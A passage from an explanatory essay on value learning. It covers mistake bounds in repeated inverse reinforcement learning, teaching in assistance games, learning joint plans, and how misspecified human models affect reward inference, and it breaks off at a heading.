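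To analyse this, Amin and colleagues describe each policy by a list x of d numbers, the shares of time it spends in each state (with later time discounted). The reference state drops out, so d is the number of states minus one. The value of a policy is then (θ* + R)·x, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in d dimensions, that always contains θ*:

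1. Start with the smallest ellipsoid around all candidates. The candidates form a cube from −1 to 1 in each direction, so this is a ball of radius √d.
2. Take the centre c as the current estimate, and propose the policy x that is best for c + R.
3. If the person doesn't object, change nothing.
4. If the person shows a better policy x*, discard every candidate θ for which (θ − c)·(x* − x) is negative.
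5. Draw the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, and go back to step 2.

Step 4 never discards the true θ*. The person prefers x* to x by more than ε, so (θ* + R)·(x* − x) > ε. The machine chose x because it looked at least as good as x*, so (c + R)·(x* − x) ≤ 0. Subtracting the second inequality from the first removes R and leaves (θ* − c)·(x* − x) > ε. The machine therefore learns from each mistake which side of a plane through c contains θ*.

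The limit on mistakes comes from comparing volumes. The cut removes half of the ellipsoid, but the new ellipsoid around the remaining half takes in a lot of extra space. A standard result guarantees that the new ellipsoid's volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one's. With d = 10, the guaranteed reduction is only about 4.4% per mistake.

The volume also has a lower bound. For a discarded θ, (θ − c)·(x* − x) < 0, and combining this with the inequality for θ* gives (θ* − θ)·(x* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x* − x add up to at most 2, so θ must differ from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one entry. Every θ in the cube that is closer to θ* than this survives, so the surviving region contains a ball of radius ε/4 even if θ* is in a corner of the cube.

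So the volume starts as that of a ball of radius √d and never falls below that of a ball of radius ε/4. The ratio of the two is (4√d/ε)^d. After M mistakes the logarithm of the volume has fallen by at least M/(2(d+1)), and it can fall by at most d·ln(4√d/ε) in total. Hence

M ≤ 2d(d+1)·ln(4√d/ε).

With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 220 × ln(126.5), or about 1,065 mistakes, however many tasks the machine faces. Greater precision (ε = 0.01) raises it only to about 1,571, while greater size (d = 100, with ε still 0.1) raises it to about 121,000.

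All this assumes that the person can show a complete policy. In practice people show single runs, which involve luck, so Amin and colleagues have the person take over from the state where the machine went wrong, because a run from the beginning might never reach the problem. The machine then averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut, which raises the bound to roughly d²/ε², times a logarithm.

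### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Amin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm makes on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Suppose each entry of θ* is a random number between −1 and 1, and each question is whether one entry of θ* + R is positive. The world chooses R so that, given what the machine has learned, both answers are equally likely. The machine is then wrong about half the time, and each answer halves the range of only one entry. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, their calculation gives a lower bound of 5 mistakes on average, far below 1,065.

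Later work suggests that the answer is closer to the lower figure, at least when the person shows the right choice in every round. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026) replaces the ellipsoid with a weighted vote. Each voter is a candidate reward with a tolerance, and votes for every option it rates within that tolerance of the best. The machine picks the option with the most weighted votes and then sees what the person chose. It removes the voters that didn't vote for the person's choice, and doubles the weight of those that voted for it but not for the machine's. The total weight never grows, but the weight of voters close to the true reward doubles with every sizeable mistake, so there can't be many such mistakes. For a linear reward with ten features, the bound allows at most 69 choices whose loss is more than a sixteenth of the largest possible.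 The bound is of order d·log(1/ε), but the vote can take far too long to compute when d is large.

Other researchers bound the total loss instead of the number of mistakes. In their version, called online inverse linear optimization, the person's criterion and the options are vectors of d numbers with length at most 1, so the loss from a single choice is at most 2. The machine sees the person's choice each time but is not told whether its own was wrong. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem to a game of finding a hidden point, using much the same subtraction as the ellipsoid proof. At that time, the known bounds either grew with the number of rounds or were exponential in d.

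Dewasurendra's vote gave the first bound of order d that holds for any number of rounds. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) matched that order with a fast algorithm, which an AI system had found from a single prompt. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the best current bound. It proves that the total loss stays below 13√d over any number of rounds, and no algorithm can improve on the order √d. For ten features, the total loss is at most about 40, so at most 403 choices can each have a loss above 0.1, though the scale differs from the one behind the figure of 1,065.

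### Few mistakes without the purpose

None of these bounds implies that the machine has learned θ*. Like the robot that copied its owner's coffee routine, a machine that keeps getting similar tasks soon stops making mistakes and stops learning. It may make its remaining mistakes much later, when it meets something unfamiliar such as a fire.

Amin and colleagues prove that if no task could make the machine err again, its estimate is within ε of θ* in every entry. But the machine can't ensure that it reaches this point when it doesn't choose the tasks, and a long run without mistakes doesn't prove that it has. They also studied a middle case, in which the environment is fixed and the machine chooses only R. The machine can then learn θ* if the available policies differ enough in every direction. If all policies spend the same share of time in some state, the person's behaviour can't reveal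 how much that state is worth.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their learner recommends about as well as the expert "without ever identifying" the expert's criterion. Sakaue (2026) notes in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* that a finite total loss doesn't even imply finitely many errors. For example, losses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1, although there are infinitely many of them.

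Repeated inverse reinforcement learning with tasks from the world guarantees a limit on mistakes in the machine's behaviour, but the machine's beliefs about its purpose converge only if the tasks happen to be varied enough.

### How far the assumptions can give way

The mistake bound of Amin and colleagues assumes that θ* never changes, the reward is linear in known features, and the person acts optimally and notices every mistake.

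A changing θ* is a serious problem for the ellipsoid algorithm, because the machine may have discarded the new value, and later cuts can't bring it back. Known changes, such as the owner being in a hurry today, can go into R. Unannounced changes in θ* itself have no simple remedy, but if people announce a change, the machine can start again from the full cube, making up to 1,065 further mistakes each time.

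Any reward on finitely many states is linear if each state counts as a feature, but d then becomes enormous. A house described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and with ε = 0.1 the bound exceeds 23 trillion mistakes. If the reward is a weighted sum of the 20 facts, the same theorem gives a bound of about 6,900. The designers therefore need a short list of features, and the true reward must be a weighted sum of them. Dewasurendra's theorem also covers curved rewards and neural networks, but for a network with a million weights, its bound on the total loss is more than three million times the largest single loss. The network must also be able to represent the true reward.

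The assumption of optimal behaviour can be relaxed further. The ellipsoid proof requires only that the person's policy beat the machine's by more than ε, so the demonstration need not be optimal. Cai and colleagues likewise assume only that the person does at least as well as the machine in each round. A single demonstration worse than the machine's policy can make the ellipsoid algorithm discard θ* permanently, but newer algorithms tolerate such demonstrations. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound that grows with the square root of the person's total loss, apart from logarithms. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) removes the dependence on the number of rounds, leaving a bound of order √d + d^(1/4)·√D, where D is the person's total loss.

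For example, if the person loses 0.01 per choice on average, D is 100 after 10,000 choices and 10,000 after a million. The number of choices has grown a hundredfold and √D only tenfold, so the machine's average shortfall tends to zero. But this shortfall is measured against what the person did, so the person's own loss of 0.01 per choice remains. People whose choices go systematically against what they want will mislead the machine.

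The last assumption, that the person notices every mistake, seems to me the hardest to meet in practice.

Amin and colleagues argue that the person only has to give a yes or no, and that a shortfall nobody notices arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. This is reasonable for a badly made coffee, but less so for a leaking pipe behind a wall. If the person notices each mistake with probability one half, the limit on the machine's average number of mistakes doubles from 1,065 to 2,130, because it learns nothing from the mistakes the person misses. If the person never notices a certain kind of mistake, the machine can repeat it without limit.

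The newer algorithms don't require anyone to detect mistakes, but they do require the person's own choice in every round, so the machine saves the person little work. Under the original protocol, the person demonstrates at most 1,065 times but has to keep checking for mistakes forever, since neither the person nor the machine can identify which mistake was the last.

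## What has been proved about learning while helping

In repeated inverse reinforcement learning, the machine proposes and the person demonstrates or objects. In an assistance game, the two act together, and the person knows that the machine is learning from what they do. Knowing this gives the person a reason to behave differently. Guarantees are then harder to prove, because the meaning of the person's behaviour depends on how the machine will interpret it.

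### Why a person should sometimes teach

In the paperclips and staples game, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. A person with θ = 0.49 would make two staples if working alone, but does better to make one of each when a machine will respond. Russell's slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, give the totals after the machine's response as $51.00 for one of each and $46.92 for two staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this game to prove that acting as though alone, which they call expert demonstration, is not always the best reply to a machine that expects it. If the person makes two staples, such a machine infers that θ is below 1/2 and makes 90 staples, for a total reward of 92(1 − θ). If the person makes one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 1/2 and makes 50 of each, for a total reward of 51. Making one of each is therefore best whenever θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and,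 by symmetry, 51/92 (about 0.554), but an expert acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

When the person teaches in this way, the average θ is still 1/2 after one of each and about 0.22 after two staples, so the machine's best batches stay the same. The two policies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing alone.

The theorem proves only that such games exist, and in this one the benefit is small. Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total from $69.00 to about $69.27, because it helps only in close cases. The same paper compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teacher visited other good areas too, and the robot then lost less reward when it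 acted by itself.

Teaching can matter much more when several goals begin with the same steps. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a kitchen where a person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but can't tell the robot which. At each step, the person and the robot each prepare one ingredient or nothing. The robot starts with meat, which both meals need. A person acting as if alone picks at random among the useful ingredients, which are bread and meat for the sandwich and all three for the soup. If the robot sees this person pick bread, the probability it assigns to the sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%.

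In the best joint plan, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have picked tomatoes. In simulations with various numbers of recipes, the best joint plan always produced the right meal, while ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

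### Computing the joint plan

The 2016 paper also shows how to find the best pair of policies. It uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ, and gives each player instructions. The person's instructions must cover every possible θ, for example "tomatoes if you want soup, nothing if you want a sandwich". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordinator faces a standard planning problem for a single decision-maker with incomplete information. It follows that in at least one best pair of policies, the machine acts on the current state and its posterior alone.

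The planning problem is still very large. With four actions for each player and six recipes, the coordinator has 4⁶ × 4, or 16,384, possible instructions at each step. Malik and colleagues noticed that the person, who knows θ, can work out their own best action once the robot's plan is given, so the planner only has to search over the robot's four actions. With three recipes, this cut the computing time from 394 to 0.11 seconds. The method also works for people who make random mistakes, as long as the chance of each action depends in a known way on its value.

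Both papers assume that the players already have a joint plan. This may be reasonable when one plan is obvious, but often there are several. A nod could mean tea or coffee, and either convention works if both players follow the same one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that programming a person to follow the agreed plan is "clearly infeasible in reality", and they don't address how two independent players could arrive at one, leaving that to later work.

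### When one move settles the goal

In some games, the players can find a plan just by reasoning about each other. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which one round of this reasoning is enough, and the person's next move then reveals the goal completely.

In one example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the third and the robot the fourth. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A person acting as if alone always places the third block at the side for the wide shape, but is equally likely to place it at the side or on top for the tall one.

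Suppose the robot starts with a probability b for the wide shape and sees the person place a block at the side. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of b / (b + (1 − b)/2), which equals 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the posterior is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put a block on top, the robot would have added one at the side, completing the tall shape again. A person who wants the wide shape therefore can't get it, whatever they do.

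Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on the posterior an inference ceiling. It applies even if the person never makes a mistake, because the action is optimal for both goals. In general, if k actions are optimal for the true goal and all of them are among the m actions optimal for the false one, then after the person takes one of those k actions, the posterior for the true goal can't exceed mb/(mb + k(1 − b)).

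To break the ceiling, the person has to think about how the robot will respond:

1. The person imagines a robot that makes the inference above but sometimes picks a worse response by accident.
2. Placing a block at the side makes this robot somewhat more likely to choose the side too. This helps a person who wants the wide shape.
3. A person who wants the tall shape does better to place a block on top, since the robot then knows that the wide shape is impossible.
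4. The real robot expects the person to reason in this way, so it takes a block at the side as a sign of the wide shape and a block on top as a sign of the tall one.

The accidents in the first step are needed to break a tie. If the imagined robot never had them, both moves would lead to the tall shape when b is 0.2, and a person who wanted the wide shape would have no reason to prefer either move.

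The theorem covers games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable, which meet two conditions. Each goal must have best teaching moves that it shares with no other goal, and the pair must achieve as much with these moves as it could if the robot already knew the goal. They proved that in these games one round of the reasoning above gives an optimal equilibrium, and that the robot's posterior for the true goal goes to 1 after a single move. The time to compute the plan grows only with the number of goals times the number of moves on each side.

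The robot's belief converges very quickly here, but the conditions are demanding. No two goals may share a teaching move, so there can't be more goals than moves. The paperclips game doesn't meet this condition, because it has three moves and infinitely many values of θ. The result also holds only in the limit of a perfectly rational person. Suppose people choose the side 70% of the time when they want the wide shape and 40% of the time when they want the tall one. With b = 0.2, the posterior for the wide shape after a move to the side is only 30%, so a robot that knows these rates still builds the tall shape.

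### Whether people teach

A robot that expects teaching can do worse than an ordinary one if the person isn't teaching. In the block example, suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and the robot knows this. The chance of building the right shape is then:

| | Robot expects people to act as if alone | Robot expects people to teach |
|---|---|---|
| Person acts as if alone | 80% | 60% |
| Person teaches | 80% | 100% |

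The 60% arises because a person who wants the tall shape but isn't teaching places the block at the side half the time, and the robot takes this as a request for the wide shape.

Milli and Dragan proved in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that, apart from ties, the worst combination in every assistance game is a person who acts as if alone and a robot that expects to be taught. A robot that expects people to act as if alone is, by definition, the best partner for people who do, so replacing it with one that expects teaching can't improve the result. If the person starts teaching the original robot, the result can't get worse, because teaching means choosing actions that work at least as well with that robot as acting alone does. Wrongly expecting a teacher is therefore never better than wrongly expecting someone who acts alone.

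They then tested the two kinds of robot on routes that 60 people had taken through small grids in an earlier experiment. Each of three tile colours could be safe or cost two points, which gave eight possible reward functions. The experimenters told some participants that another person would learn from their route, and paid them for that learner's points as well as their own. These participants often visited several safe colours or walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

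Even when learning from people who were trying to teach it, the robot that expected teaching inferred the reward function slightly less accurately than the ordinary robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. This was partly because only 70% of these people fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one. They must also have departed from the teaching model in other ways, because when Milli and Dragan simulated a population with the same mixture, the robot that expected teaching was still 90% accurate and did better than the ordinary robot. Giving the robot a model that predicted the real teachers' actions better did not improve its inferences.

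Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that expects people to teach it responds more to what they do, which gives them more control over the outcome. The block example supports this, since the ordinary robot never builds the wide shape for anyone. In that example, though, expecting teaching gives better results on average only if more than half of people teach. The experiment can't show how many people would teach a robot, because its participants were teaching another person. Malik and colleagues found some signs of teaching with a robot in a pilot study they describe as very preliminary.

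### Learning a plan by playing

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study how two players without a joint plan could reach one, a question the 2016 paper left open. Their learning algorithms for repeated assistance games are the first that run efficiently and come with a guarantee. Earlier work computed plans for known games or, as with a system called AssistanceZero, showed good results in experiments.

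As an example, suppose a person wants one of ten drinks each morning and signals by putting a mug in one of nine places. The robot sees the mug and makes one of the ten drinks. The game proceeds as follows:

1. Before play begins, nature fixes the whole sequence of preferences, θ⁽¹⁾ to θ⁽ᵀ⁾.
2. In each round, the person sees that round's θ and acts. In the example, the person puts down the mug.
3. The assistant sees the action, but not θ, and responds.
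4. Both receive and see the same reward, a number between 0 and 1.

The person knows θ, so they can work out what every other response would have earned, while the assistant learns only what its own response earned.

Assistance regret compares the rewards the person and the assistant earn with those of the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with knowledge of the whole sequence of preferences. In this pair, the person's policy assigns a place to each drink they might want, and the assistant's policy assigns a drink to each place. If the person wants each of the ten drinks equally often, the best pair succeeds on 90% of mornings, because nine places can represent only nine drinks. The guarantee's benchmark is 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's total reward.

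Even this small game has about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs of policies, too many for the players to compare one by one. But once the assistant's policy is fixed, the person's best policy is easy to find. The assistant's policy works like a menu with one entry for each place, and each morning the person picks the entry that suits them best. The players therefore only have to find a good policy for the assistant.

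A menu's value has diminishing returns. Adding cocoa helps on mornings when someone wants cocoa, but listing it a second time adds nothing. Mathematicians call functions with this property submodular, and there are good methods for finding sets that nearly maximise them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a method that first allows fractional entries, which makes the problem smooth and the solution easy to improve step by step. It then picks whole entries at random in proportion to the fractions.

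The 63% comes from this last step. Suppose each of the nine places has a 1/9 share of cocoa. In the smooth version, these shares count as one full cocoa. If each place then gets cocoa independently with probability 1/9, cocoa appears somewhere on the menu with probability 1 − (8/9)⁹, or about 65%. With more places, this probability falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of "yes". RP contains those that can be solved quickly by a randomised algorithm that never wrongly answers "yes" and has a limited chance of missing a correct "yes". Few computer scientists expect the two classes to be equal. The proof uses the known hard problem of choosing k sets from a list to cover as many elements as possible. In the example, each response could be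 a tray with several drinks, and the players would have to choose the nine trays that satisfy the most wants. The barrier is computing time in large games. A game with three preferences, three signals and three responses has only 729 pairs of policies, so a computer can compare them all.

### A stable person and an adaptive assistant

The two players must also arrive at the same menu without talking about it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues solve this by having the person run the menu-finding algorithm privately and act as if the assistant were already following the current menu. The assistant learns the menu by trial and error, treating each mug position as a separate problem and favouring the drinks that have earned high rewards there.

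Every time the person moves to a new menu, some of what the assistant has learned becomes wrong. The person's algorithm therefore has to be stable, changing menus rarely, and the assistant's has to be adaptive, recovering quickly after a change. The paper's central lemma shows that total regret is at most the regret of the person's private plan, plus the assistant's loss while it catches up after each change, plus a small term for the chance of unusually many changes.

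If we ignore logarithms and the numbers of actions, the private plan has regret of order √T and changes about √T times. An assistant facing p changes has regret of about √(Tp). Setting p = √T gives √(T × √T) = T^(3/4), the rate in the first theorem. In a million rounds, for example, the person would change menus about 1,000 times, and the regret would be of order 31,600.

The second theorem improves the rate to √T, again ignoring logarithmic factors, by letting the players agree on a code beforehand. When the menu changes, the person plays a random string of actions that both players know, then uses further actions to spell out the new menu. With nine places and a million rounds, the string takes 13 placements of the mug and the menu takes another 10. The assistant then follows the new menu at once. The string is long enough that it has less than a one in a million chance of ever appearing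 by accident.

To show that √T is the best possible rate, the paper uses a game in which the person has only one action and the assistant must guess which of two preferences is slightly more common. In T rounds the assistant can't reliably detect a difference of about 1/√T, and a wrong guess loses that much reward in every round, or √T in total. But this argument measures regret against the full benchmark. It doesn't show that √T is necessary against the lower benchmark, because random guessing in this game earns half of the possible rewards, well above 63% of what the best pair earns.

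### How long the learning takes

Regret of order T^(3/4) means the average loss per round shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. With the code, it shrinks like 1/√T, and the same improvement takes 100 times as many rounds. If the average loss is 0.1 after 1,000 rounds and each round takes a minute, reducing it to 0.01 would take about 19 years without the code and about 69 days with it.

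The bounds also depend on the numbers of actions. The theorems leave a constant factor unstated. If that factor is 1, then for nine signals and ten responses the bound drops below 1 per round only after about two billion rounds with the code, and about 80 trillion without it. Until then the bound is uninformative, because no pair can lose more than 1 per round. The algorithms may learn much faster than these worst-case bounds suggest, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the numbers of actions may be loose. For now, the theorems establish that efficient learning is possible in principle, but not that a household robot would learn within its owner's lifetime.

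### What the guarantee requires

The assistant must see the true reward in every round, which makes its task much easier than in the original game, where it had to infer everything from behaviour. It needs no prior, no human model and no estimate of θ, so the theorem guarantees a small total loss relative to the 63% benchmark without requiring beliefs to converge. Relying on an observed reward also brings back the difficulties with reward signals. If the person gives full marks to a drink that is slowly making them ill, the assistant will keep serving it, and its measured regret will stay low.

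The person must follow the prescribed algorithm, which involves keeping a record of all past preferences and repeatedly recalculating a menu of fractions. People don't decide where to put a mug this way. For the first theorem, the assistant can use any algorithm that adapts to changes at the best possible rate.

Part of the guarantee still holds if the person does something else. The bound on the assistant's own loss compares it with the best responses to whatever the person is doing, provided the person's policy changes rarely. If the person keeps to a fixed habit, the assistant's average loss relative to the best responses to that habit goes to zero, and here the benchmark is 100% of what those responses achieve. But the habit may be a poor one. A person who always puts the mug in the same place will get the same drink every morning, the one they want most often, even on days when they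 want another.

Preferences must not react to play. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that otherwise regret can grow in proportion to T, whatever algorithms the players use. In the mug game, the robot can correctly identify a given drink more than half the time only if there is some place that it interprets as that drink with probability above one half. Each place can meet this condition for only one drink, so with nine places and ten drinks, at least one drink has no such place. An opponent who knows the history and the players' algorithms can make the person want such a drink every morning.

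The pair then succeeds at most half the time on average, while the best fixed pair, chosen afterwards, succeeds at least 90% of the time. The reduced benchmark is 63% of that, or about 57%, so the players fall short of it by about 7 percentage points however long they play. Real preferences rarely change in ways that work against the players this much. Someone who tires of coffee after a week of it has preferences that react to play, but in a regular way that an assistant could perhaps learn. The theorem rules out a single guarantee that covers every kind of reaction, but it doesn't rule out guarantees for milder kinds.

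Finally, no action can have lasting consequences, because each round starts afresh, and a mistake loses at most 1. The assistant can therefore learn by trying responses that may be bad, and it has to do so again after the menu changes unless the players have a code. This is harmless with drinks, but a robot that could use a shredder would have to try that too, even though shredding can't be undone.

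These theorems therefore don't cover the 2016 game, in which one θ stays fixed while actions change the world for later steps. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues suggest future work on long interactions under a fixed preference and on whether players can reach the √T rate without agreeing on a code.

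## When people's choices do not match what they want

The assistant in a repeated assistance game does not need a model of the human because it observes the true reward in every round. A machine that observes only what people do has to infer what they want from their choices, which requires an accurate model of how people choose.

### Two models of how people choose

The simpler of the two usual models is the optimal chooser, who always takes an action of the highest value. Slips have probability zero under this model, so a machine that uses it can rule out θ* permanently after seeing one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference based on the optimal chooser tolerates no misspecification.

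The other is the Boltzmann chooser, also called noisily rational, who takes better actions more often:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person's choices get closer to optimal. For example, if tea is worth 1 more than coffee, the person picks tea 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

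A machine uses the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. If someone picks tea over coffee 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1, so β times the difference in value must be ln 4, or 1.39. Tea is then worth 1.39 more than coffee if β is 1, and 0.69 more if β is 2. A wrong β only rescales the rewards, and this matters only if the machine has to compare them with a reward it already knows.

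The Boltzmann model tolerates some other errors. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a machine that uses the model still finds the best policy as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

People who make systematic errors break this condition. Suppose someone wants to take a pill every evening but forgets seven evenings out of ten. With β = 1, the machine infers that skipping the pill is worth ln(7/3), or 0.85, more to this person than taking it. Watching for longer only makes the machine more certain of this.

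### The chess player who keeps losing

A machine could try to learn people's biases along with their wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

Suppose a machine watches someone lose at chess every week. The player may want to win but play badly, or may be an expert who wants to lose, like a parent playing a small child. The machine can't always tell which from the moves, because an expert who wanted to lose after a convincing struggle could make exactly the same moves as a poor player. An expert who only wanted to lose would be easier to identify, since they would give away the queen at once.

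Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R). They prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π.

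When a person chooses optimally, observing them in more environments often reduces the ambiguity about what they want. It doesn't resolve the ambiguity that arises when choices may not match wants, because the theorem already assumes the machine knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its loss at least half the largest possible. For example, if a machine must serve one of two drinks, each worth between −1 and 1, it can lose at most 2. If it cannot tell which drink the person prefers, the best it can do is toss a coin, which in the worst case loses 1 on average.

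### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R). Several absurd explanations of the chess player are then very simple:

- The player wants nothing and follows a fixed script.
- The player gets a reward for making exactly these moves, and always does whatever pays most at once.
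- The player wants to lose, but plans as though wanting to win.

No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the player's moves, because running the explanation produces the moves. The script and the reward for exactly these moves each add only a few lines to that description, so both are close to the shortest possible explanation.

Suppose the sensible explanation of a chess player's moves is that the player wants to win, looks two moves ahead and tends to overlook knights. Reversing the reward, and having the planner reverse it again before planning, gives an explanation in which the player wants to lose. The two reversals cancel, so both explanations predict the same moves, including the blunders with knights. Written as programs, the explanations are nearly the same length, and which one is shorter may depend on the programming language rather than on the player.

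The weaker part of the paper's argument is the claim that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann state only as a conjecture. They point out that a sensible explanation must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But any full description of behaviour has to reproduce such effects too. If wants and biases produce the behaviour, describing them might be the shortest way to describe it.

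I don't think the conjecture matters much for the conclusion, because the reversed explanation doesn't depend on it. A machine that accepted that explanation would work against everything the person wants.

### Assumptions that break the tie

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these assumptions from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and a machine would need them too.

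For the chess player, it would help to assume that people satisfy their wants better than they would by acting at random. This rules out a player who wants to lose but plans to win, and a player who wants nothing. It doesn't rule out a player who is rewarded for making exactly these moves, because that player succeeds perfectly. To rule out that player, the machine needs an assumption about rewards, such as that people care about results like winning and not about each movement of a piece. To interpret the forgotten pills, it must also account for the fact that people forget things they care about.

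The Boltzmann model and the optimal chooser are both normative assumptions. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the earlier results on identifying a reward, which all assume one planner or a narrow family of them.

The machine could also count some of what people say as evidence of what they want. A person who says "I wish I had taken my pill" has told the machine that skipping it was a mistake. The essay *Normative assumptions* discusses the assumption that stated regret is accurate. It also considers extending that assumption to everything people say, but notes that people sometimes lie or mislead.

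A machine might also look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confident play that his hand is better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but they lead to the same action. The steps of her reasoning would show which one is right, provided the observer knows what each step refers to. Working that out for a human brain is a separate, hard problem.

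Designers also have to decide whose assumptions to use. People from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and people who hear an argument sometimes change their minds about which choice was rational.

### How wrong the model can be

No model of human behavior will be perfect, so it matters how much damage a small error does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives both a worst case and a reassuring result.

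Hong and colleagues' worst-case result applies when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any human model, any set of observations and any error size, however small, they construct a person who differs from the model by less than that amount, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but whose reward the machine gets badly wrong.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. Suppose a person with θ near 0 also has an irrational liking for a tiny interval right next to 1. If the machine's only observation falls in that interval, it infers that θ is near 1. Narrowing the interval can bring the model arbitrarily close to the truth, and the machine will still draw the wrong conclusion from such an observation. However, the person would hardly ever pick a number from so narrow an interval.

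The reassuring result holds on average over the data and requires a condition called strong log-concavity. For any choice the person might make, the graph of the logarithm of its probability against θ must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0, so it has at most one peak and no flat stretches. Roughly, this means that if raising the reward of chocolate has made someone prefer chocolate to vanilla, raising it further never makes them switch back. By the theorem, the average squared error in θ is at most 2D/c, where D is the divergence between the person and the model at the true reward.

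With plenty of data, the reason is fairly simple:

1. For each θ, take the average log-probability that the machine's model gives to the person's choices. The machine picks the value θ̃ at which this average is highest. Because the curve bends by at least c, the average at θ* is lower by at least (c/2)(θ̃ − θ*)².
2. No model can predict the person's choices better, on average, than the person's true choice probabilities do. At θ*, the machine's model falls short of those by D. The average at θ̃ can therefore be at most D higher than the average at θ*.
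3. So (c/2)(θ̃ − θ*)² is at most D, and (θ̃ − θ*)² is at most 2D/c.

For example, if c is 2 and D is 0.01, the error in θ is at most 0.1. Reducing D to 0.0001 lowers this maximum to 0.01.

The worst case breaks the condition because the person likes the tiny interval only at certain values of θ, which makes the probabilities jump. It also relies on unrepresentative data, which matter little in an average. But ordinary behaviour can also break the condition. Hong and colleagues give an example with nine squares in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

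The experiments fit the reassuring result. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about the future, while the machine modeled them as Boltzmann choosers. The machine's error in the reward grew as the simulated people departed further from its model, but small departures never caused large errors.

Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The machine had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then gave the machine models of human play that mixed this program with a near-optimal pilot. The more closely the model matched the real players, the better the machine located the pad.

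This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number in the reward. The models also improved by moving directly towards the players' actual behaviour, and designers who don't know how people actually behave can't count on improving their models that way.

### The case for pessimism

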